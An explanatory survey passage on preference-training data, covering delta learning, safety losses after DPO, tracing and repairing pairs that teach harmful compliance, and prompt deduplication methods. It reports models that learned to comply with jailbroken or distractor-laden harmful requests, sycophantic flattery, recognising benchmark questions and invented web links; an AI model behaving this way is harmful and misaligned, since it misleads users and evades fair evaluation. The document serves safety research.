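For the main test, the researchers used the prompts and the 8B SFT model from Tülu 3 but replaced all the answers. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. The average over 11 general benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from the official Tülu 3 data, although the 3B model itself scored only 57.5. The same pair of source models raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, which also matched the result from its official data. GPT-4o's labels matched the original ones in 80.5% of the Tülu pairs, and training with them instead made little difference to the average.

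The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Average performance rose with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were about as good as the trained model's own. Pan and colleagues, who used the same SFT model, found that the quality of the chosen response mattered much more than the gap. Both findings could be true, because Pan and colleagues measured their largest gains on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of the 11 scores in this average.

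Two pairings made the trained model worse, both with chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected ones from a 14B or 32B model. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, as in likelihood displacement. The researchers suspect that this does more harm when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then makes good responses less likely.

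#### The cost in safety

An appendix to the same paper reports scores on six safety benchmarks. The first column of scores below averages the 11 general benchmarks, and the jailbreak column averages three of the six safety benchmarks. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Preference pairs | General | Safety | Jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 92.6 | 89.2 |
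| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 89.3 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 87.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 85.5 | 74.7 |

Among the four datasets, the more one improved general performance, the more it reduced safety. Four are too few to establish a rule, but a developer who chose by the general average would have picked the least safe model. Almost all the loss in safety was on the jailbreak tests. On the other three benchmarks, which mostly test plain requests, the average never fell by more than 0.6 points.

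The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that preferring answers from Qwen 2.5 3B may have made the trained model easier to jailbreak, because Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks less well than the 1.5B model, averaging 57.6 against 71.1. This can't fully explain the result, since Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than its 1B version, yet training on that pair still lowered the model's score by eight points. The second explanation is that all four datasets used the same prompts. If few of these prompts produce answers that differ usefully in safety, the model can't learn that difference from the pairs, whichever source models are used. Testing this would require keeping the source models and changing the prompts.

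### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies largely agree on general abilities. Neither found that a model needs answers from a much stronger one. Wang and colleagues got similar scores with a model's own answers. The delta learning experiments produced large gains with answers from small models, on a wider set of benchmarks that also tested code and instruction following.

The safety results are harder to compare. In the delta learning data, as in the worst datasets in *More is Less*, the author always determines the label. Yet the delta-trained models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, while the models in *More is Less* often complied with them. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

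| | *More is Less* | *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for preference training | 10,000 from a safety dataset | About 265,000, mostly general |
| Trained models | Six, with 7–8 billion parameters | Mainly Tülu 3 8B |
| Author of the rejected response | The trained model, in the worst datasets | A small model from the same family as the chosen response's author |
| Main safety test | 100 AdvBench requests | Six benchmarks, including jailbreaks |

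The source of the rejected response may matter most. When the model being trained wrote it, training pushes the model directly away from its own way of answering, including its refusals. In the delta learning data, the model being trained wrote neither response. The two models that wrote them come from one family and probably share much of their style, although the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The Tülu 3 model's SFT data also included about 111,000 safety prompts, which may have made its refusals harder to train away.

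For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much wider gap in model size than the 3B and 1.5B pair in the main delta learning test. For the Instruct models, they added pairs from a larger pool of models, with a language model as the judge, and found that the two kinds of data gave complementary gains. The 7B Instruct model's safety average hardly changed in this stage, so the large losses in the earlier experiments are not inevitable. But its training differed from those experiments in many other ways, and we can't tell from the average which kind of pair helped or hurt.

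Using only one pair of source models may also limit the gains. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports results for Qwen 2 1.5B Instruct on seven general benchmarks. Training on the original preference mixture for OLMo 2 1B raised the average score by 3.18 points. When all the answers came from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, the gain was only 0.17 points, and the best single pair in the comparison produced a gain of 1.32. The trained model was much smaller than Tülu 3 8B, which may explain some of the difference.

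A model can pick up unwanted behaviors from its source models even when the prompts seem unrelated to those behaviors. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The experiments included training the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on Olmo 3's Instruct pairs, and on Tülu prompts with answers from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B. Ways of responding to harmful requests might transfer in the same way.

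## Tracing a behaviour to its prompts and repairing the data

When preference training weakens a model's refusals, as it did in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, developers must find the responsible pairs among hundreds of thousands before they can repair the data. A keyword search can find harmful requests, but it can't identify which of them changed the model. Researchers have therefore searched with the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. One method traces a change that someone has already noticed back to the pairs. Another predicts what a model will learn from the pairs, so developers can use it before training.

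### Ranking pairs by their activations

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model carried out some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction (a distractor), such as a word limit. To describe this change in numbers, the researchers took a prompt $x'$ that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. They ran both responses through the SFT model and averaged the activations in one layer over the tokens of each response. If $\bar a(x,y)$ is this average for a prompt and a response, the change in behaviour is

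$$v_{\text{change}}=\bar a(x',y_{\text{DPO}})-\bar a(x',y_{\text{SFT}})$$

Every preference pair gets a similar vector, the chosen response minus the rejected one:

$$v_{\text{pair}}=\bar a(x,y_c)-\bar a(x,y_r)$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\text{score}=\frac{v_{\text{change}}\cdot v_{\text{pair}}}{\lVert v_{\text{change}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{pair}}\rVert}$$

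A score near 1 means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the new behaviour differs from the old. A score near −1 means the pair trains the model in the opposite direction, and one near 0 means the two differences are unrelated. The score depends only on the direction of the vectors, so a pair of very similar responses can score as highly as a pair with a sharp contrast.

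The method assumes that a behaviour such as complying with harmful requests corresponds to roughly one direction in the activations. This is often true but isn't guaranteed. Comparing gradients is a more direct way to estimate how training on one preference pair affects another response, but it takes much more compute.

To get a reliable direction, the researchers averaged the change over 150 prompts. They had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful prompts, then sampled answers from the SFT and DPO models with and without a distractor. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer only from the DPO model and only with the distractor. To check the direction, they added twice the averaged vector to the SFT model's activations as it generated answers. Harmful answers to prompts with distractors rose from 0% to 29%, while answers to plain harmful requests hardly changed.

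Activation ranking of all 378,341 pairs took 12 hours on one high-end chip and cost about 30 dollars. A gradient method called LESS cost about 320 dollars, and having a language model judge the toxicity of every response cost about 500 dollars. The 30 dollars doesn't include the search for the 150 prompts, which required sampling up to 3.2 million answers. LESS used the same prompts, but the judge didn't need them, so activation ranking may not be the cheapest way to trace a single behaviour.

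### Removing pairs and switching labels

The researchers then either removed the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the chosen one, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They tested each model on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a distractor, sampling 100 answers per prompt. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with a human reviewer on 90.6% of 500 answers.

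These are the results of changing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset. The last column gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Change to the data | Harmful answers | GSM8K (maths) | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5 | 6.8% |
| Removed at random | 6.7% | 72.0 | 8.8% |
| Removed by gradient ranking | 5.8% | 71.8 | 8.4% |
| Removed by toxicity judge | 3.6% | 72.9 | 9.2% |
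| Removed by activation ranking | 2.9% | 72.9 | 9.2% |
| Switched at random | 5.0% | 68.5 | 10.8% |
| Switched by gradient ranking | 2.5% | 69.4 | 9.2% |
| Switched by toxicity judge | 3.7% | 68.2 | 8.8% |
| Switched by activation ranking | 1.7% | 68.2 | 11.2% |

Removing the pairs selected by activation ranking reduced harmful answers by 63% without lowering the maths score. Removing random pairs had little effect.

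Switching the targeted labels cut harmful answers by 78%, but switching 30,000 random labels as a control achieved almost half of that reduction. The random switches also lowered the maths score by four points and raised refusals of safe prompts, much as the targeted switches did. Wrong labels probably weaken everything that DPO teaches, including the tendency to give harmful answers. The SFT model refused 14.4% of the safe prompts, so switching labels may have partly returned the model to its behaviour before DPO.

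The best ranking method also depends on how many pairs a developer removes. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the rate fell to 3.5% with the toxicity judge, 3.8% with gradient ranking and 5.1% with activation ranking. Switching 3,000 labels had little effect with any method. Small gaps between methods may be due to chance, because the rate after random removal varied from 6.7% to 8.2% depending on how many pairs were removed.

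In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Some of these requests are not dangerous, such as one for a medieval-sounding insult for someone called Tobi. Many developers would want a model to write it, so a person should look at the ranked pairs before switching their labels.

#### Removing whole source models

The ranking can also help trace the behaviour to source models. A pair had a 0.8% chance of landing in the top 3,000 across the whole dataset, but a 1.9% chance if its chosen response came from InternLM 2.5 20B. In a variant of the ranking that compares each pair with all 150 vectors separately, the four most over-represented models were GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B and two InternLM models. When the researchers removed every pair that contained a response from any of these four, harmful answers fell to 1.2%, the lowest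 rate in the study, and the maths score was 74.2.

This repair is blunt. The four models wrote the chosen responses in about 92,600 pairs, so it removed at least a quarter of the dataset. Other rankings gave partly or entirely different models, and removing those also lowered the rate to between 2.3% and 3.3%. Without a test that removes four source models at random, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from picking the right ones.

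#### Finding changes nobody has looked for

The same vectors can reveal changes that no one thought to test for. The researchers compared a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of preference pairs, then grouped the prompts and pairs that had similar patterns of scores. One group showed the model learning to use bold headings, and another showed it learning to give longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests along with the mislabelled pairs that encouraged compliance. The same groups appeared in other random samples, and the method also found a group of harmful role-play prompts in Olmo 3 7B. A person still has to read the examples in each group and decide which changes are a problem.

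### Grouping prompts with a sparse autoencoder

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start from the preference data and examine what its labels reward. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. Theirs has about 65,000 features and uses about 128 for each token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as an apology or a web link. A single feature can be very narrow, so the team groups features that tend to occur together.

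The prompt-side view looks for prompts of a certain kind and asks how the chosen responses to them differ from the rejected ones. For each pair $i$ and each group of response features $R_m$, the team computes

$$u_{i,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{g\in R_m}\left(\frac{D_{i,g}-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

$D_{i,g}$ is the activation of feature $g$ in the chosen response minus its activation in the rejected one. Subtracting the dataset's mean $\mu_g$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_g$ puts all features on the same scale. If $S_k$ is the set of pairs whose prompts most strongly show features of group $k$, the final score is

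$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in S_k}(u_{i,m})-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin S_k}(u_{i,m})$$

Suppose the feature group is refusal and the prompts ask for taboo fiction. If $u$ averages −0.6 for these prompts and 0.1 for the rest, the score is −0.7, so the labels discourage refusal much more for taboo fiction than for other prompts. A count over the whole dataset might not show this, as in the earlier example with fiction prompts.

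The response-side view shows where in the dataset the labels favour a given feature of the responses. The team sorts the pairs into 512 groups by the features that appear in either response, ignoring which was chosen, because sorting by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would build the preference being measured into the groups. For each pair, the team counts the relevant features that appear in more than 1% of tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, and subtracts the number for which the reverse is true. It then compares each group's average with the average for all other pairs, which corrects for general differences, such as longer chosen responses showing more features of every kind.

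To filter out flukes, the team splits the dataset in two and keeps a result only if it has the same direction in both halves.

#### How well the labels predict the change

Bhalla and colleagues tested these predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and then on Dolci Instruct DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed. Predictions from the response-side view accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9), compared with 58% for the prompt-side view (R² = 0.58).

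The model's behaviour on rare kinds of prompts is harder to predict. A prompt group often makes up about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs. These pairs contribute little to the average gradient, and the model's answers to prompts in the group may depend more on what it learns from similar prompts outside it. The high R² of the response-side view is an average over many features, so the method may predict some harmful behaviours better than others. The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training data.

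Both views still revealed specific problems in Dolci. The response-side view showed pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. The prompt-side view showed pairs that reward questionable fan fiction and flattering replies to speculative physics. Bhalla and colleagues work at Goodfire, which sells a tool based on this method, so independent tests would be valuable.

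### Four ways to repair the training

Once developers know which concept they don't want a model to learn, they can remove the pairs that teach it or leave the data alone and change the training. Bhalla and colleagues compared four options, all based on the idea that a model is less likely to learn an unwanted concept if something else already accounts for it.

Removing data is the simplest. Developers can drop whole pairs or, when the behaviour is confined to a few words, just the tokens involved.

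Reward shaping keeps the pairs but changes how much each one counts. A classifier or a feature of the sparse autoencoder gives each response a score $s$ for the unwanted concept, and the developers subtract a multiple of that score from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

In DPO, the correction goes into the margin, so the pair weight from the gradient becomes

$$w=\sigma\big(-\Delta-\lambda\,[\,s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\,]\big)$$

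Suppose $s$ measures harmful compliance and the correction has magnitude 2. At the start of training, the correction cuts the weight of a pair whose chosen response complies from 0.5 to 0.12, and raises the weight of a pair whose chosen response refuses from 0.5 to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen the training signal for refusal as well as weaken the signal for harmful compliance.

Activation steering adds a vector for the concept to the model's activations during training. The vector makes the model more likely to express the concept without any change to the weights. Inoculation prompting does the same with text by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. Developers leave this request out after deployment.

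#### Planted traits

The team first tested the repairs on traits they had planted themselves. They changed about 5% of the SFT and preference data so that the preferred responses were, for example, relentlessly cheerful or full of references to goblins. All four repairs reduced the traits, but removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits such as formality or overconfidence, which run through a whole answer and don't depend on particular words.

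#### Safety and general ability

To study safety, the team trained four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests in all four. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so a good repair should restore only the refusals of harmful ones.

| Repair | Effect on refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pairs | Blocks some of the harmful signal but can't add a stronger refusal signal | Mostly kept |
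| Reward shaping | The most consistent rise in refusals of harmful requests without more needless refusals | Keeps much of the gain from DPO, but less as λ grows |
| Activation steering | Weaker, and depends on which response the team steers | No clear advantage over reward shaping |
| Inoculation prompting | No consistent improvement, so the team dropped it | Not compared |

Steering failed at first, when the team applied it to the chosen responses. After training, the refusal vector had much less effect on the model, probably because the weights had adjusted to cancel out the steering. Applying it to the rejected responses worked better, because some of those were refusals that training on the data taught the model to avoid.

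Developers can trade general ability for refusals by adjusting λ, the strength of reward shaping. In a separate experiment that used reward shaping to make Llama 3.1 8B more playful, the model's general scores fell as its playfulness increased.

Concepts also overlap. When the team tried to reduce only one kind of formatting, such as bold text, most repairs also reduced emojis and tables. Using narrow autoencoder features caused fewer side effects but reduced the target formatting less. A developer who tries to suppress compliance with harmful requests could face the same problem, because the score for harmful compliance may also be high for helpful answers to harmless questions that sound alarming.

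#### Rare behaviours

The repairs worked less well on behaviours that were each tied to a particular kind of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues tested four of these in Llama 3.1 8B: flattery in physics discussions, questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing web links in answers on sensitive subjects. DPO made all four more common. The best repair for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links. The team measured these by counting all links in the answers, because a manual check had found that almost none were real.

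Removing matching pairs from the preference data may not be enough to stop a behaviour. When the team did this for fan fiction, DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The model had already learned to write such stories, and other fiction pairs in the preference data may have reinforced the behaviour.

The results for flattery were similar. The SFT model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy, and DPO barely changed those scores. Strong reward shaping only brought the model back to about the SFT level, and the strongest settings lowered its general scores. Repairing preference data can't be expected to remove what a model learned before preference training.

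### When removing examples has little effect

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee found that this problem may be widespread in SFT. They started with a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B taken after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that focuses on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained it on about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of the SFT data for the model's reasoning version. To save computing, they trained a small set of added weights and kept the original weights fixed.

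The researchers studied seven behaviours that became more common during SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples in several ways, using a language model as a judge, a simple classifier on activations, a comparison of activations before and after training, and a gradient method. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

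For most of the behaviours, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples described someone's feelings or concerns as valid, but the model still used such phrases when trained without the top-ranked 10% of the data. Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples that the judge or the classifier ranked highest made the model refuse less.

A control experiment suggests that the ranking methods themselves weren't at fault. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to remove half of the mixture:

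| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Every method found more of the risky examples than chance would, and the judge found nearly all of them. Filtering can therefore work well when one identifiable part of the data causes the problem.

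#### Behaviours the model already had

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other behaviours were already present in the model before SFT, as part of a general way of acting like an assistant, and that almost any training on assistant conversations could bring them out. When they trained the model only on coding problems, it still became more likely to present both sides of an issue and give liberal answers. Refusals didn't increase, but they returned when the researchers mixed the examples most associated with refusal into the coding data.

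This explanation is plausible because the mid-training data already included material from Tülu 3. Filtering was somewhat more effective when training started from a checkpoint before mid-training, but the model still kept much of the behaviour. Alternatively, SFT may teach these behaviours through small cues spread across so many examples that removing a quarter of them isn't enough.

The experiment is limited by how poorly the retrained model acted as an assistant. In a separate test, 49% of its answers were usable, in-role replies, compared with 98% for the official SFT model. Some behaviours may therefore have changed only because the model became better or worse at acting as an assistant. In one case, filtering seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to be an assistant.

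The result for bold text is also in dispute. Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training data, and the model used bold text just as often as before. One reader tried a quick replication and found that removing the markers did reduce the use of bold when it covered the right examples. The reader also found that the starting model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, but cautioned that different test questions could explain the gap.

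These results don't contradict the successful repairs in OLMo 2. Rosser and Lee studied SFT, where each example has a single answer, and their activation method compared two versions of the model rather than a chosen response with a rejected one. Refusal was also the behaviour they could filter, which fits the large drop in safety when Lambert and colleagues left the safety data out of Tülu 3's SFT mixture. The SFT version of OLMo 2 almost never complied with the test requests, so DPO had introduced the fault and changing the DPO data could remove most of it.

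## Detecting duplicate and near-duplicate prompts

A developer who corrects the label on one preference pair may leave uncorrected copies of it elsewhere in the dataset. Copies also change the prompt distribution. A short program can find identical copies, but near-duplicates are harder to find because changing one word can barely affect a request's meaning or turn it into a different request.

### Where the copies come from

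Many open datasets take their prompts from the same few collections. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) lists the sources of the preference datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. Both draw on ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct and FLAN, and Nectar also includes UltraFeedback, so a mixture of the two can contain the same prompt several times. Djuhera and colleagues faced this problem when they built UltraMix, because TuluDPO already contains UltraFeedback prompts and ORPO is a mixture of older datasets.

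According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), several snapshots and processed versions circulate under the name ShareGPT, including one with 77,000 conversations cleaned of web formatting. Two datasets could therefore contain the same conversation, one with leftover formatting and one without, and an exact-text search would treat the two copies as different.

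Developers also create near-duplicate prompts on purpose. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 65,792 prompts with added constraints in OLMo 2's preference data, alongside 117,025 prompts reused from SFT. The mixture can contain both a prompt and its constrained version.

Templates also produce near-duplicates, as with Egida's jailbreak styles and the fill-in sentences in the multilingual safety data for Apertus. Web text has the same pattern. The examples in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) include advertisements for holiday flights that match almost word for word except for the countries, dates and airports.

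### What to compare

Before measuring similarity, a developer has to choose which parts of each example to compare. These could be the prompt alone, the whole conversation, or the conversation plus both responses.

In a dataset like UltraFeedback, four answers to one prompt can make six pairs. Deduplicating by prompt alone keeps only one of those pairs, while deduplicating by the prompt and both responses keeps all six. In conversations with several turns, comparing only the user's first message would merge every chat that opens with "Hi, can you help me?"

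In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the full key for a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They discarded an example only if its conversation history, chosen response and rejected response all matched another's. This removes repeated copies of a pair but keeps pairs that have the same prompt and different responses. That suits their purpose of training reward models, since each new pair of responses gives the model another comparison to learn from.

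Matching on the full key also leaves contradictory pairs in the dataset. Suppose the helpful answer about the frozen Python script is the chosen response in one source and the refusal is the chosen response in another. The prompt and the two responses are identical, but the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, so the keys differ and both pairs remain. In DPO, equal numbers of these opposing pairs would cancel each other out. Liu and colleagues use reward models to check the labels at a later stage, which may resolve some of these conflicts.

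Other projects compare prompts. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes removing records with repeated prompt IDs from a version of UltraFeedback, which eliminated only 11 of 61,135 records. This check would miss most near-duplicates, because a reworded prompt would normally have its own ID. Pan and colleagues required every prompt to be unique and absent from the SFT data, but collected several responses to each one.

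CuratorKIT, an open-source tool for preparing training data, finds duplicates by comparing different fields for different types of data. It compares the instruction and the answer for SFT examples, and adds the chosen and rejected responses for preference pairs (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). A developer who wants to know how often each prompt appears would have to check the prompts separately.

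### Exact matching

Exact matching takes four steps:

1. Join the parts of the example that make up the key.
2. Normalise the text, for example by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and reducing repeated spaces to one.
3. Run the result through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. CuratorKIT uses SHA-256, which gives identical texts the same code and almost certainly gives different texts different codes.
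4. Look the code up in a table of earlier codes. If it is already there, mark the example as a duplicate. Otherwise, add it to the table.

The program reads each example once and never compares two texts directly, so it can process millions of examples quickly.

The only likely mistakes in exact matching come from normalisation. If the program removes all punctuation, "How do I sort a list in C++?" and "How do I sort a list in C#?" both become "how do i sort a list in c", although they ask about different programming languages. If it removes too little, it can miss a copy that differs only by a stray space.

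### MinHash

Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity, and comparing every pair of prompts takes a lot of computation. A dataset of 260,000 prompts contains about 34 billion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates how much two texts overlap and avoids most of these comparisons.

The program first breaks each text into short overlapping pieces, such as runs of five words or three characters. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pieces from two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in either:

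$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

To estimate the Jaccard similarity of two texts, the program uses a hash function to give every piece of each text an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number from each text. Every piece in the two texts combined has the same chance of getting the smallest number. If the piece that gets it occurs in both texts, their minimums match; otherwise they differ. The probability that the minimums match is therefore the share of pieces that occur in both texts, which is the Jaccard similarity.

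Comparing one minimum from each text gives only a match or a mismatch, so the program repeats this with many hash functions. Each text's list of minimums is its signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the texts' similarity. With 128 hash functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate is usually within about 0.07 of that value.

#### How bands find candidates

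To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the program divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, called rows, and hashes each band as a unit. Two texts become a candidate pair if they match on every number in at least one band.

Let $s$ be the similarity of the two texts. One number agrees with probability $s$, so a whole band of $r$ numbers agrees with probability $s^r$ and fails to agree with probability $1-s^r$. All $b$ bands fail with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance that at least one band agrees is therefore

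$$P(\text{candidate})=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of 5 rows and a similarity of 0.8, any given band agrees with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.328. All 20 bands disagree with probability $0.672^{20}$, or about 0.0004, so the program finds the pair with probability 0.9996. Lee and colleagues used a much larger signature of 9,000 numbers, or 450 bands of 20 rows in this notation. The table compares the two settings.

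| Similarity | Chance with 20 bands of 5 rows | Chance with 450 bands of 20 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Nearly 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.0004 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.995 |

Both settings find nearly all pairs with a similarity of 0.8, but the smaller signature also finds almost half of those at 0.5. Adding rows makes each band harder to match, while adding bands gives each pair more chances to match. Increasing both makes the cut-off sharper but requires more computation.

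A candidate is only a possible match, so the program then checks it more carefully. Lee and colleagues calculated the actual Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and, if it was above 0.8, the edit similarity:

$$\text{EditSim}(x,y)=1-\frac{\text{EditDistance}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and $|x|$ is the length of a text in tokens. Two texts counted as duplicates if this similarity score was also above 0.8.

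#### The size of the pieces

Longer pieces make MinHash stricter, especially on short prompts. A text of $m$ words contains $m-n+1$ runs of $n$ words. Changing one word in the middle replaces $n$ of these runs. If no run occurs twice, the similarity between the old and new texts is

$$J=\frac{m-2n+1}{m+1}$$

When texts are compared in five-word pieces, a text needs at least 49 words to keep a similarity of 0.8 or more with a copy that has one word changed. With 13-word pieces, it needs at least 129. Many prompts are much shorter, so settings designed for web pages can miss obvious near-copies in a preference dataset.

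### Embedding search

Both methods so far compare strings of characters, so neither can recognise a request that uses different words. Embedding search compares meaning:

1. Run each prompt through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The model's training places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Look up each prompt's nearest neighbours. CuratorKIT can use FAISS, a library that searches large collections of vectors without comparing every pair.
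3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each prompt and its neighbours, and mark pairs above a threshold as duplicates.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose this method for *Fine-T2I*, a dataset of prompts and images for training image generators. A language model had written the prompts, and many used similar phrasing to ask for different pictures. The researchers worried that MinHash would delete such prompts for their shared wording. To reduce the number of comparisons, they split the prompts into 128 groups, removed duplicates within each group and then looked for matches across groups. With a cosine threshold of 0.8, this reduced the number of prompts from 44.8 million to 5.56 million.

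The right cosine threshold depends on the embedding model, because each model spreads texts out differently. A pair of prompts that scores 0.8 with one model might score 0.9 with another, so a developer who changes models needs to set the threshold again.

### Four prompts compared

The following example starts with the prompt "You are a friendly cooking teacher. Explain in simple steps how a beginner can bake bread for 4 people using only basic kitchen tools."

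It has four variants:

- **Copy:** the same words, with different capital letters and an extra space.
- **Number:** "6 people" instead of "4 people".
- **Paraphrase:** "Pretend to be a kind baking tutor. Tell a novice, one stage at a time, how to make a loaf that feeds four with ordinary equipment."
- **Salmon:** the original sentence with "salmon" in place of "bread".

The table compares each variant with the original after normalisation. The Jaccard values are exact, but the cosine values are invented because real ones depend on the embedding model.

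| Variant | Same hash? | Jaccard, pairs of words | Jaccard, runs of three characters | Cosine (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number | No | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase | No | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Salmon | No | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Exact matching finds the copy and nothing else. It makes no false matches, but it misses the changed number and the paraphrase.

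MinHash on word pairs with a threshold of 0.8 also matches the prompt with the changed number, but it wrongly merges the salmon prompt, which needs a different recipe. The two prompts get the same score because each differs from the original by one word, so no threshold can separate them. Edit similarity has the same problem, because one substitution in 24 words gives both prompts a score of 0.96.

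By default, CuratorKIT compares runs of three characters with a threshold of 0.85, and at that setting it would merge both prompts too. The prompt with the changed number scores higher than the one with salmon only because "4" is shorter than "bread". With runs of 13 words, the similarity for the changed number falls to 0.26, and MinHash would miss it.

Of the three methods, only embedding search can find the paraphrase. With the invented values, a threshold of 0.8 would catch it but also merge the salmon prompt. A threshold of 0.92, the value in CuratorKIT's example settings, would keep the salmon prompt but miss the paraphrase.

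Whether two prompts that differ only in a number count as duplicates depends on the task. A request for a recipe for six people is almost the same as a request for four. In a maths problem, a new number usually means a new answer, and a dataset may include several versions so that the model learns the method instead of memorising one result.

One-word changes matter even more in safety data, where a harmful request and its harmless lookalike may differ only in the name of an object. A program that merges them removes the contrast that teaches a model when to refuse. One precaution is to merge similar prompts only if they have the same safety label.

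### Groups and chains

After finding matching pairs, the program collects them into groups. It usually treats each prompt as a point and draws a line between every two that match. Points that can be reached from one another along these lines form a group, called a connected component. The developer then decides which copy in each group to keep.

Similarity thresholds can group prompts that don't match each other, whereas exact matching only groups identical prompts. Suppose someone edits the bread prompt three times, changing "4" to "6", then "bread" to "salmon", then "beginner" to "child". Each version has a word-pair similarity of 0.84 to the one before. The original and the final version have a similarity of only 0.59, but the chain of matches puts them in the same group. A developer who keeps one prompt per group would lose two of three different requests.

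Large templated datasets are especially prone to such chains. In C4, a collection of web text, Lee and colleagues found about 1.8 million groups of just two documents and 280 groups of more than 5,000, the largest with 250,933. They don't say how many members of the largest group didn't match one another directly, but a group of that size needs checking before anyone reduces it to a single text.

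A developer can avoid chains by comparing each new prompt only with the prompts already kept, and discarding it if it is too similar to any of them. Every discarded prompt then has a close match in the final dataset. However, the result depends on the order in which the program reads the prompts. If it reads the bread prompt first, it discards the version for six people and keeps the salmon version for six, because the salmon version's similarity to the original is only 0.70. If it reads the version for six people first, it discards both of the others.

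### Long shared text and short additions

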